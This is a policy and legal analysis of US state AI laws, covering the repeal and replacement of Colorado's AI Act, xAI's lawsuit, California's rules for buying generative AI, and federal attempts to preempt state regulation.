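Suppose a Denver bank rents a language model from a large AI company and uses it to build a tool that reads loan applications and recommends whether to lend. Under the 2024 act, the bank would have been a deployer. If it fine-tuned the model on its past lending decisions and this created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, it would also have become a developer.

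The act was less clear about whether the AI company also had duties. It placed duties on the developer of a high-risk system without specifying whether that meant the bank's tool or the model inside it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill as introduced, the bill would have set separate rules for general-purpose models, including a requirement for a detailed summary of training content. It would also have required machine-readable marks in synthetic output. Colorado's final act left out these provisions, though California adopted similar ideas later in 2024.

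xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the company's Grok model was itself high-risk, because recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. xAI had an interest in this broad reading, since it could challenge the act only if the act applied to it. A developer that wanted to avoid the duty of care could have replied that the duty covered only "intended and contracted uses" and that its terms of service prohibited lending decisions. This reply would have failed if it had sold the bank the model for that purpose. The act's exclusion for chatbots would not have helped either, because it ended once a chatbot became a substantial factor in a decision.

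The act also treated a bank as compliant if regulators already examined it under equivalent rules on AI. A similar exemption for insurers also covered the developers that supplied them, but the one for banks did not. An AI company that supplied a bank could therefore have had duties under the act that the bank did not have.

### Two years of attempts to change the act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks and that the House approved it by 41 votes to 22. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 but expressed "reservations". In his signing statement, quoted in xAI's complaint, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition". Within a month, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez,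 announced that they wanted to revise it.

Industry groups wanted their own revisions. BSA, a trade group for software companies, marked up a copy of the act that December (*Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024). But some of the most effective pressure came from Democrats. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) lists a US senator, two members of Congress, Denver's mayor and Weiser among those who pressed for a delay. They and Polis asked for the act to take effect in January 2027. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and the special session that August only moved the start from February to 30 June 2026. By then Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, was calling it "really problematic".

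One difficult question was who should be liable when an AI tool discriminates. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes a proposal Polis released in March 2026. It would make the developer liable if the deployer used the tool as designed, and the deployer liable if it altered the tool or used it in a way the developer had not intended. The legislature adopted a version of this in SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May.

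Rodriguez sponsored both laws. He told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026) described the replacement bill as business-backed and reported that Polis called it "a model for the rest of the country" and said replacing the original law would boost innovation.

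### What the 2026 act repealed and what replaced it

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the 2024 act's entire text and replaces it with new rules.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | No such duty |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Uses, data, limits, tests for discrimination, safeguards | Uses, data categories, known limits, instructions for use and human review |
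| Developer's public summary | Required | No duty |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No duty |
| Deployer's risk programme and impact assessments | Required, except for some small firms | No duty |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
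| Time to correct a violation | No set period | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The new act also clarifies when it covers general-purpose models. A company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designed or marketed the component for use in a decision tool, or contracted for that use. It does not count as one if a customer builds the component into such a tool without the company's actual knowledge. If the AI company in the Denver example sells a general model and its terms prohibit lending decisions, it will very probably have no duties. If the company advertises the model for loan underwriting or signs a contract for that use, it must supply the documentation.

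The 2026 act is harder on developers in one respect. It states that they can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws when a deployer uses their product as intended, and it directs courts to divide fault between the two companies. If a court finds the AI company 30% at fault for a discriminatory loan refusal and the bank 70%, the AI company generally can't make the bank cover its share by contract, because the act voids such clauses.

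Lawyers and commentators describe the change differently. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) emphasises the loss of the duty to prevent discrimination, while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its results. "Refines" is defensible from the viewpoint of rejected applicants, who keep the main rights to information and correction. But the change is a retreat in the regulation of developers, because they no longer have to look for discrimination before it happens, and a lawsuit afterwards depends on someone noticing it.

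#### Start date and draft rules

The new duties take effect and the old ones are repealed on 1 January 2027. SB 26-189 does not postpone the 2024 act's start date of 30 June 2026, so on a literal reading the original act has been in force since then and will remain so until the end of the year, although many summaries treat it as already repealed. This has had little practical effect, because a court order bars Weiser from enforcing the act and, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, he confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer.

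Weiser must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January. His office published a draft on 6 October and told businesses that it would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind the state, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The Chamber's complaint about timing is fair, since companies may see the final rules only days or weeks before they apply. But heavy enforcement is unlikely at first, because the legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

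### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department

xAI, which was already suing California over its training-data law, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. It argued that the 2024 act would force it to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on race and diversity, in breach of the First Amendment. It also claimed that the act was too vague, regulated conduct outside Colorado and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

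On 24 April, the Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws, joined the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation. The department argued that the act violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

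Part of this argument is plausible. If a lending tool approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap isn't necessarily illegal, but a cautious lender might adjust the results by race to avoid an investigation. The objection to the diversity exemption is weaker. The exemption only kept certain conduct, such as widening a pool of applicants, outside the act's own definition of discrimination, and other civil rights laws still applied to that conduct.

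No court has ruled on these arguments. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* shows that both sides agreed to a pause, which a magistrate judge ordered on 27 April. Under the order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction, and Weiser may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request. The order also covers replacement legislation, and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI. If Colorado adopts its rules on 15 December and the court rules on 1 April, Weiser could not pursue violations of the new act that occur up to 15 April.

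The rewrite removed much of what the plaintiffs challenged. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that it omits the diversity provision. It also drops the duty to prevent unintentional discrimination. xAI could still argue that the documentation rules compel speech, but it might first have to show that it markets Grok for decisions such as hiring, or knows that customers have contracted to use it that way.

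### Virginia's veto and Texas's narrower law

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in early 2025. Like Colorado's act, it would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It covered only systems specifically intended for consequential decisions, so it would have excluded most general-purpose models. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025. He wrote that its "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-changing industry and would most burden small firms and startups without large legal departments. He also argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection already applied to AI.

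In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a broad bill, HB 1709, with a duty of care and impact assessments similar to Colorado's. Business and conservative groups attacked it as too burdensome, and in March 2025 he introduced the much narrower HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. The act's first stated purpose is to advance the responsible development of AI, and its second is to protect people from foreseeable risks. It also lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months with relief from some state rules.

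HB 149 prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or crime, or produce child sexual abuse material, among other things. A difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent. The hiring tool that penalises employment gaps would be legal under this act unless the state could show the company meant to exclude women. Developers have little to document in advance, but they may need records of a system's purpose if the attorney general investigates.

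### Why duties to prevent discrimination lost ground

Federal pressure came too late to have started the retreat. Polis expressed his doubts while Joe Biden was president, and Virginia's veto and Texas's narrower bill both date from March 2025. President Trump's order against state AI laws, which criticised Colorado's act, followed in December. Federal pressure may have affected the final negotiations, and Colorado's legislature passed its rewrite less than three weeks after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit. But Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) dates the proposal from Polis's working group to 17 March, before xAI sued. The same administration opposed state regulation of frontier models, yet Illinois passed its safety law. Federal criticism of Colorado continued after the rewrite. *Trump administration targets state AI laws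 over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the act that the state had replaced.

The number of firms affected explains more. SB 53 applies to a few AI developers, while Colorado's act covered lenders, landlords, hospitals and employers, many of which have trade associations that know their legislators well. Banks and other industries, as well as technology companies, objected even to the lighter 2026 act at an October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The number of firms can't be the whole explanation, though. California's AB 2013 covers developers of every size and took effect on time, but it only requires them to post a web page.

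Youngkin's argument about small companies is a weaker explanation for Colorado's rewrite. The 2024 act already spared many small deployers, but not small developers, its most expensive duties. If small firms had been the main problem, legislators could have raised the 50-employee limit or extended it to developers. Instead they removed the duties for companies of every size.

The vagueness of the duty probably mattered most. A developer can easily tell whether it has published a safety framework, but much less easily whether it has taken reasonable care against discrimination, partly because measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a lending tool is equally accurate for two groups of 100 applicants, and predicts that 60 people in one group and 45 in the other will repay. To approve equal numbers, the lender must either approve 15 people predicted to default or reject 15 predicted to repay.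 If it follows the predictions, approval rates differ. The act did not specify which result was acceptable.

Frontier safety legislation shifted in a similar way, from SB 1047's duty of reasonable care to the disclosure rules of SB 53 and its successors. Colorado's 2026 act also relies mainly on documentation and notices. Open-ended duties to prevent harm lost support in both areas, but frontier safety legislation recovered sooner because its supporters accepted disclosure earlier.

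Opponents of discrimination rules could also point to existing law, as Youngkin did. Civil rights statutes already prohibited discrimination in hiring and lending, whereas no comparable statute dealt with catastrophic risk from AI models. But a rejected applicant often doesn't know that software was involved and so has little reason to sue. The argument became weaker in April 2025, when Trump told federal agencies to give less priority to cases about unintentional discrimination.

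Some states have kept rules on unintentional discrimination but apply them to the company that uses the AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The employer is responsible even if it bought the tool, and the law does not separately require the tool's developer to test it.

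## Rules for state agencies that buy and use generative AI

When a state buys generative AI, it can ask the developer for information and safeguards that no statute requires, because the developer is free not to sell. California has written detailed terms of this kind, but the strictest cover only purchases that an agency itself rates as risky. Since 2025, the state has also made ordinary office tools much easier to buy.

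### The order and statute behind California's rules

Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on 6 September 2023. It directed agencies to try out generative AI while studying its risks, and it led to purchasing guidelines in March 2024. The guidelines required agencies to assess a tool's risks, test it for bias and accuracy, and set up a team to monitor it, but each agency still decided whether to buy, according to StateScoop's *‘Tools, not rules’*.

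SB 896, which Newsom signed in September 2024, put parts of this policy into statute. It regulates the state's conduct and places no direct duty on developers. California Government Code section 11549.65 requires Cal OES to analyse, "as appropriate", how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. An agency that uses generative AI to communicate with people about government services must also tell them so and explain how to reach a human employee.

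State policy goes a little further. The California State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* requires that people be able to opt out of the AI and speak to a person. The manual also applies the training-data law, AB 2013, to the state. An agency that builds a generative AI system for the public must post a summary of the training data and update it every year. The law does not require private developers to make this yearly update.

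### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a California department wants software that reads housing aid applications and flags missing documents, and a software company offers to build it on a large AI developer's model. The purchasing rules apply whatever the price.

Under the State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI*, a department first defines what it needs, and its chief information officer must then confirm that the purchase may go ahead. If the department learns about the AI later, because a bidder discloses it or an existing supplier adds an AI feature, it must assess the risk at that point instead.

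Before awarding the contract, the department rates the risk as low, moderate or high on a standard form and completes a separate privacy assessment. If the rating is moderate or high, it must consult the state's Department of Technology. The housing tool would probably rate at least moderate, since it handles private data and could affect who receives aid. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) also requires the form for tools that agencies already owned, but not for uses that involve no state data.

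The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures* (2025) sets out a fixed clause that every written invitation to bid must include. The bidder's main duty is to notify the state in writing if it will supply generative AI, or use it for work that "materially impacts" a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. The administrative manual's examples of such work include writing source code, examining non-public data and drafting reports without human review, but a bidder would not have to report using a chatbot to edit its cover letter.

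The state may disqualify a bidder that hides its use of AI. If a bidder discloses it, the state may add contract terms, or withhold the contract if it considers the risk unacceptable.

Until 2025, bidders made this disclosure on form STD 1000, stating whether they would use or offer generative AI and giving details if so. The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) abolished the form and left bidders to write their own notices. This saves paperwork, but the notices will be harder to compare because bidders no longer answer the same questions.

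For moderate and high risks, the department must also check the vendor against federal security and AI risk standards. The vendor must document how it developed and trained the system, including where the datasets came from and which pre-trained models it used. These documents could be more informative than the vague public summaries that developers have posted under AB 2013, but they go to the agency, not the public.

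#### The contract terms

All contracts must include standard terms on generative AI. The California Department of General Services' *Information Technology General Provisions Cloud Computing Services* (2025) lets the state order a supplier to stop using undisclosed AI that materially affects the work. The cloud terms also require the supplier to keep state data in the continental United States, report a data breach within 48 hours and pay for an independent security audit afterwards. The 48-hour deadline is shorter than SB 53's 15 days for critical safety incidents, but it protects only the state's data. A model that hacked another company would not trigger it unless state data was involved.

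The California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP* appears to be an earlier version of these clauses, since it still refers to the abolished form. The final wording may differ. It lets the state treat a serious failure to disclose as a breach and terminate the contract. It also bars suppliers from training AI on non-public state data without written permission and makes them liable for hallucinations (false or misleading output) that damage the work. If the housing tool wrongly reported that an applicant's documents were missing, the software company would be liable to the state. Its contract with the model's developer would determine whether it could recover the money from them.

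When the rating is moderate or high, the department's chief information officer and the Department of Technology decide which further terms to add from California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025). These require the supplier to:

- measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of the training data over time, and share both the measurements and the data itself on request;
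- do the same for the AI's output;
- put a watermark or other digital identification on AI output that materially affects the work;
- give the state free, reasonable access to security logs.

The labelling term covers text as well as pictures, while California's AI Transparency Act leaves text out. The standard terms define training data as anything used to train, tune, test or validate the AI, so a literal reading of the training-data term would let California ask to inspect the data behind a leading commercial model. xAI went to court to avoid publishing a summary of such data.

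A large developer seems very unlikely to agree to this in full. The contractor may also be unable to comply, because a software company that rents a model usually has no access to the model's training data. The state can approve changes to its standard terms, and a narrower promise covering only the data that the contractor adds seems more likely.

#### Monitoring

Once the tool is running, the department's contract manager must keep checking it for errors, bias and invented content, and watch for AI that the supplier has not reported. A new AI feature may require a contract amendment. Staff must also start the purchase's description in the state's contract register with "GenAI", which should help officials find these contracts later. These duties are demanding for a contract manager, who may have no technical training, so the rules direct managers to work with their department's AI specialist.

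### The quicker route for office tools

Agencies avoid most of these steps in many purchases. In July 2025, the California Department of Technology renegotiated its cloud contracts so that agencies could buy AI models through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It had also opened an online marketplace of pre-approved products, which agencies can buy without a risk form, according to the department's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025).

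The state then negotiated statewide contracts for general office tools. Under the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, an executive agency that rates its use as low-risk keeps the form on file instead of submitting it. The 2025 manual had required agencies to submit the form for every risk level. Cities, counties and state bodies outside the governor's direct authority are only encouraged to assess the risk.

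A light process makes sense for a tool that corrects grammar, but the definition of an office tool also includes research and data analysis. The same chatbot can summarise both meetings and applicants' medical histories. If an agency rates the risk of a use too low, nobody outside the agency has to review the rating before the purchase.

### Executive Order N-5-26

Newsom's order of 30 March 2026 was meant to add questions about a vendor's conduct. California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications, in which companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against:

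- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent;
- harmful bias in models, or a lack of governance to reduce it;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

The order also called for recommendations on how to avoid contracts with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

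California's Executive Order N-5-26 does not yet require vendors to attest to anything. It describes certifications that "may be" added to state contracting and sets no consequence for a company that cannot certify. The recommendations were due by 28 July, but the state does not appear to have published or adopted them. Newsom mentioned no resulting certification when he cited N-5-26 in his September order on AI safety.

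Under the order, if the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk, California's chief information security officer must review the label. If it is improper, the state will tell its agencies how to keep buying from that company. The Pentagon had given Anthropic this label after the company refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later blocked the label, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

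Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that purchasing rules are faster than legislation and harder to undo than policy. They are faster, but it is doubtful that they are harder to undo, because a new governor can revoke an executive order, and Xavier Becerra takes office in January 2027. A statute would last longer. SB 892, a 2024 California bill, would have required contracts for automated decision systems to include a completed risk assessment and procedures for monitoring harmful incidents, but it did not become law.

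### New York, Kentucky and the bans on DeepSeek

New York's LOADinG Act, which Hochul signed in December 2024, originally required human review and regular impact assessments for automated decisions by state agencies. A chapter amendment in early 2025 shifted the emphasis to disclosure, through an inventory kept by the state's technology office, and protected public employees from losing their jobs to AI. Kentucky's SB 4 of 2025 set up a committee to write standards for agencies' use of AI. Agencies there must disclose when they use generative AI in decisions about people or businesses.

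Both laws bind agencies, so they affect a developer mainly when an agency needs information to complete an assessment or a registry entry. California's contract terms affect the supplier more directly, because the state can demand data from the supplier and end the contract if the supplier refuses.

In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from government devices, and other states followed. Governors worried that the Chinese government could obtain users' data. DeepSeek could not get the bans lifted by disclosing more about its training or passing a safety test, because neither would change who might control the data. However, DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so an American company can run the model on its own servers without sending data to China. Whether a state agency may use that version depends on the wording of each ban.

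### What states have obtained from developers

California's largest announced deal is with Anthropic. Since June 2026, state agencies, cities and counties have been able to buy Claude at half price per seat, with free training and technical help, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). The Next Web calls it the first major agreement from N-5-26's framework, but Newsom announced it a month before the recommendations on certifications were due. Neither the governor's announcement nor the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) mentions any change to how Anthropic trains or tests Claude, or any special disclosure to the state.

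The deal also creates an awkward relationship, because Cal OES uses Claude to find and fix security flaws in state software and also receives frontier developers' incident reports under SB 53. An office can supervise a company whose product it buys, but it needs to keep the two roles separate.

Massachusetts signed a contract with OpenAI in early 2026 to bring ChatGPT to nearly 40,000 employees. The state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* says that the assistant runs in a "walled-off environment" and that staff prompts do not train public models. The Shoestring (2026) reported that State Representative Erika Uyterhoeven criticised the contract's lack of clear privacy protections. The ban on training is useful to the state, but OpenAI already offers it to business customers as standard, so it is weak evidence that a state buyer led OpenAI to change its product.

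States have limited leverage over the models themselves. If Massachusetts paid $20 a month for each of 40,000 employees, the contract would be worth $9.6 million a year. That is enough to obtain a discount, staff training or a secure environment, but it is unlikely to persuade a developer to retrain a model it sells worldwide.

California can strengthen its position with model developers through Poppy, its own assistant, which it opened to departments across the state in July 2026 after a pilot with more than 2,700 employees. Poppy offers several companies' models through one state-run platform (California Department of Technology, *Poppy*, 2026). If one developer refused the state's terms, employees could switch to another model without learning a new tool.

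### Whether agencies report what they use

The best public evidence on agencies' compliance comes from the yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated systems required by a related law, AB 302 of 2023. These systems assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions on jobs, housing or health care. The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report*, received responses from 197 agencies, none of which reported a high-risk system.

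That was wrong. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) pointed out that the prison system had used COMPAS, a tool that scores people in custody, for at least a decade. The state's employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, including an unemployment fraud detector, a tool that looks for AI-written student work, and COMPAS. The department surveyed 182 agencies, and this time it also interviewed those that reported a system. Six agencies then withdrew their entries after deciding their systems did not meet the legal definition. The interviews could therefore identify systems that were reported by mistake, but not agencies that wrongly reported having none.

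In CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson name two systems that agencies still have not disclosed, one of which has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. They note that agencies face no penalty for leaving a system out, and argue that transparency laws make automated decisions seem normal without controlling them. Agencies went from reporting zero systems to reporting six, which suggests that closer questioning improves disclosure. But the criticism of self-reporting is sound, since each agency decides whether its own system counts.

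The only entry in the inventory that clearly used generative AI was a customised chatbot that California State University tried out for reviewing job applications and then dropped. KPBS notes that the inventory omits Poppy and the university's ChatGPT contract, though a general writing assistant may not meet the definition of a high-risk system. State policy separately requires executive agencies to keep a list of their high-risk uses of generative AI, but they must send it to the Department of Technology only when asked.

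## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but told his advisers not to ask Congress to override state rules on government purchasing or child safety. The order still targeted most other duties that states place on AI developers. Congress has considered overriding them several times since May 2025 but has not done so.

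### The legal routes

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority over state law. Congress can expressly override state laws by including a clause in a statute that specifies which ones it displaces. The effect depends largely on the clause's wording. For example, a clause about the development of AI models would probably displace much of California's SB 53 but leave in place Utah's rule that a business must disclose its use of a chatbot.

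Courts can also infer preemption from a federal statute that doesn't mention state law if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state regulation. For example, if Congress ordered developers to keep their assessments of catastrophic risk secret, a developer could not comply and also publish the summaries that SB 53 requires, so the federal rule would prevail. Such arguments currently have little basis because there is so little federal law on AI development.

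A federal agency can displace state law too, but only within the powers Congress has given it. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) ban on all state net neutrality rules, because the commission had said it lacked the authority to impose such rules itself. Since 2024 courts have also interpreted unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

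The federal government can also offer states money on condition that they do not enforce a law. The law stays valid, and the state can refuse the money. Congress must state the condition clearly, the condition must relate to the purpose of the grant, and the sum can't be so large that the state has no real choice. Officials who distribute the money generally can't add conditions that Congress did not authorise.

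Finally, the Justice Department or a company can ask a court to strike down a state law under the Constitution itself. xAI's lawsuits against California and Colorado rely partly on the First Amendment. Opponents of state AI laws also make a broader argument about interstate commerce.

A president cannot void a state law by executive order. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties precedence over state law, whereas an executive order is mainly an instruction to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure with a memorandum, even to carry out an international court's judgment. A president can, however, order agencies to write rules, attach conditions to grants or sue.

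### The Commerce Clause argument after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits what states may do when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine appeals to critics of state AI laws because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule can change the model people use in Ohio. In the December order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

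The broadest version of this argument was that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. Pork producers used it to challenge California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many ordinary state laws affect people in other states, and that the older cases the producers cited had concerned laws that favoured local businesses.

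The producers also argued that the burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed the benefit to Californians. They lost on this too, but the justices disagreed about why. Five of the nine thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, still voted against them because she thought a judge could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to how farmers treat pigs.

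An AI company might therefore do better than the pork producers did under this balancing test. It could argue that safety benefits are easier to compare with costs than moral objections are. But it would have to persuade a court that its costs clearly outweighed protection against mass casualties, which courts usually treat as an important public interest.

SB 53 would be hard to challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. It treats developers in Texas and San Francisco alike, and writing a framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue far less, proportionally, than rebuilding barns costs a pig farmer. A state rule that required changes to the model itself would be more vulnerable, since the developer would have to change its product for everyone or maintain a separate version. *Ross* also left room for challenges to laws that directly regulate business with no connection to the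 state. California would have a weak case for applying SB 53 to a company that trained a model in Texas and offered it to nobody in California.

None of this limits Congress, whose own power over interstate commerce clearly lets it set national rules for AI developers and displace state ones.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans made the first serious attempt to override state AI laws by adding a ten-year moratorium to Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted criminal penalties, laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI, and general laws that treated AI like other technology.

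The moratorium would have blocked enforcement of California's training-data law, Colorado's AI Act and, once it passed, California's SB 53. It included no federal safety rules to replace them.

Senators could pass the spending bill by a simple majority, but only if each provision had a real effect on the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of $500 million in new funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. A state could have kept its laws by refusing the money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with more exemptions. She then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the whole provision.

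The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, because Senator Ted Cruz voted for removal after his compromise collapsed. That September, he proposed a "light-touch" plan that could also preempt state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

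### The defence bill

In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. To stop it, opponents would have had to vote against a bill that also covered military policy and troop pay.

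Many state officials from both parties objected, including Republican governors and attorneys general. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that the defence bill was not the right place to override state AI laws and that leaders would look for another. The leaders had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws would have stayed in force. Trump signed his executive order nine days after Scalise's statement.

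### Executive Order 14365

The order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gave federal agencies several ways to work against state laws in the meantime.

| Part of the order | Instruction | Deadline | Legal effect on a state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3 | Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | None until a court rules |
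| Section 4 | Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | None by itself |
| Section 5 | Commerce withholds some broadband money from listed states; other agencies consider grant conditions | 11 March 2026 for the broadband notice | Law stays valid, but the state may lose money |
| Section 6 | FCC considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Preemption only if the FCC has the power |
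| Section 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its law preempts state rules on AI output | 11 March 2026 | A policy statement does not bind courts |
| Section 8 | White House advisers draft a recommendation to Congress | None | None unless Congress acts |

The task force and the recommendation to Congress have had the most visible results. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026 and intervened in xAI's Colorado lawsuit that April, but the intervention has not led to a ruling that a state AI law is unconstitutional.

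Other steps in the plan depended on the Commerce list. Commerce could use it to refer laws to the task force, it determined which states would lose broadband money, and the FCC's deadline began only once Commerce had published it. Trump required the list to cover laws that make models alter truthful output and laws that compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The second category could include SB 53 and AB 2013 if xAI's view of the First Amendment is right.

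#### Broadband money

The broadband money comes from a $42 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to connect homes and businesses. Section 5 targets the funds intended for purposes other than building networks. California might reasonably question the connection between a safety framework and rural internet access. Trump's order addresses this objection by directing Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI services that need fast connections. That link is weak, especially for a law that applies to a few developers, and the order allows the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

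Section 5 also calls for other agencies to assess whether they can attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state with a listed law might have to sign an agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the money. For example, a three-year research grant could suspend enforcement of a state law for three years without a vote in Congress or the state legislature.

#### The agencies' powers

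The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and no statute clearly gives it authority over the documents that AI developers publish. It would struggle to preempt SB 53 for the same reason it lost in 2019.

The FTC's task rests on a different theory. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and Trump's advisers argue that a state requires deception when it makes a developer change a truthful answer. In the order, Trump gave the example of Colorado's 2024 act, which he said might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. But a lender that openly adjusts its tool's scores to reduce such differences is not obviously deceiving anyone. The theory also doesn't clearly apply to SB 53, which doesn't require a model to change its answers.

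#### Recommendations to Congress

The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI, which it described as inherently interstate and tied to national security. It also asked Congress to bar them from unduly burdening the use of AI for otherwise lawful activities, and from penalising developers when someone else uses a model illegally.

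The first of these requests would have displaced the frontier safety laws, but the White House did not propose comparable federal safety duties. The last request might have affected the shared-fault rule in Colorado's 2026 act.

The executive order's exemptions, which covered child safety and data centres, applied only to the recommendation to Congress. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law if it considered the law unconstitutional or inconsistent with Trump's policy.

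### White House pressure on Utah

The administration also lobbied state legislators directly. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have protected whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House opposed the bill in a memo to Utah's Senate leaders, calling it "unfixable". The bill had not become law when the session ended in March.

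Other factors may have contributed to HB 286's failure, since many state bills fail without federal opposition. But the bill resembled SB 53 far more than it resembled Colorado's discrimination act, and it included protections for children. The memo therefore suggests that the White House objected to state frontier rules even when they mostly required disclosure.

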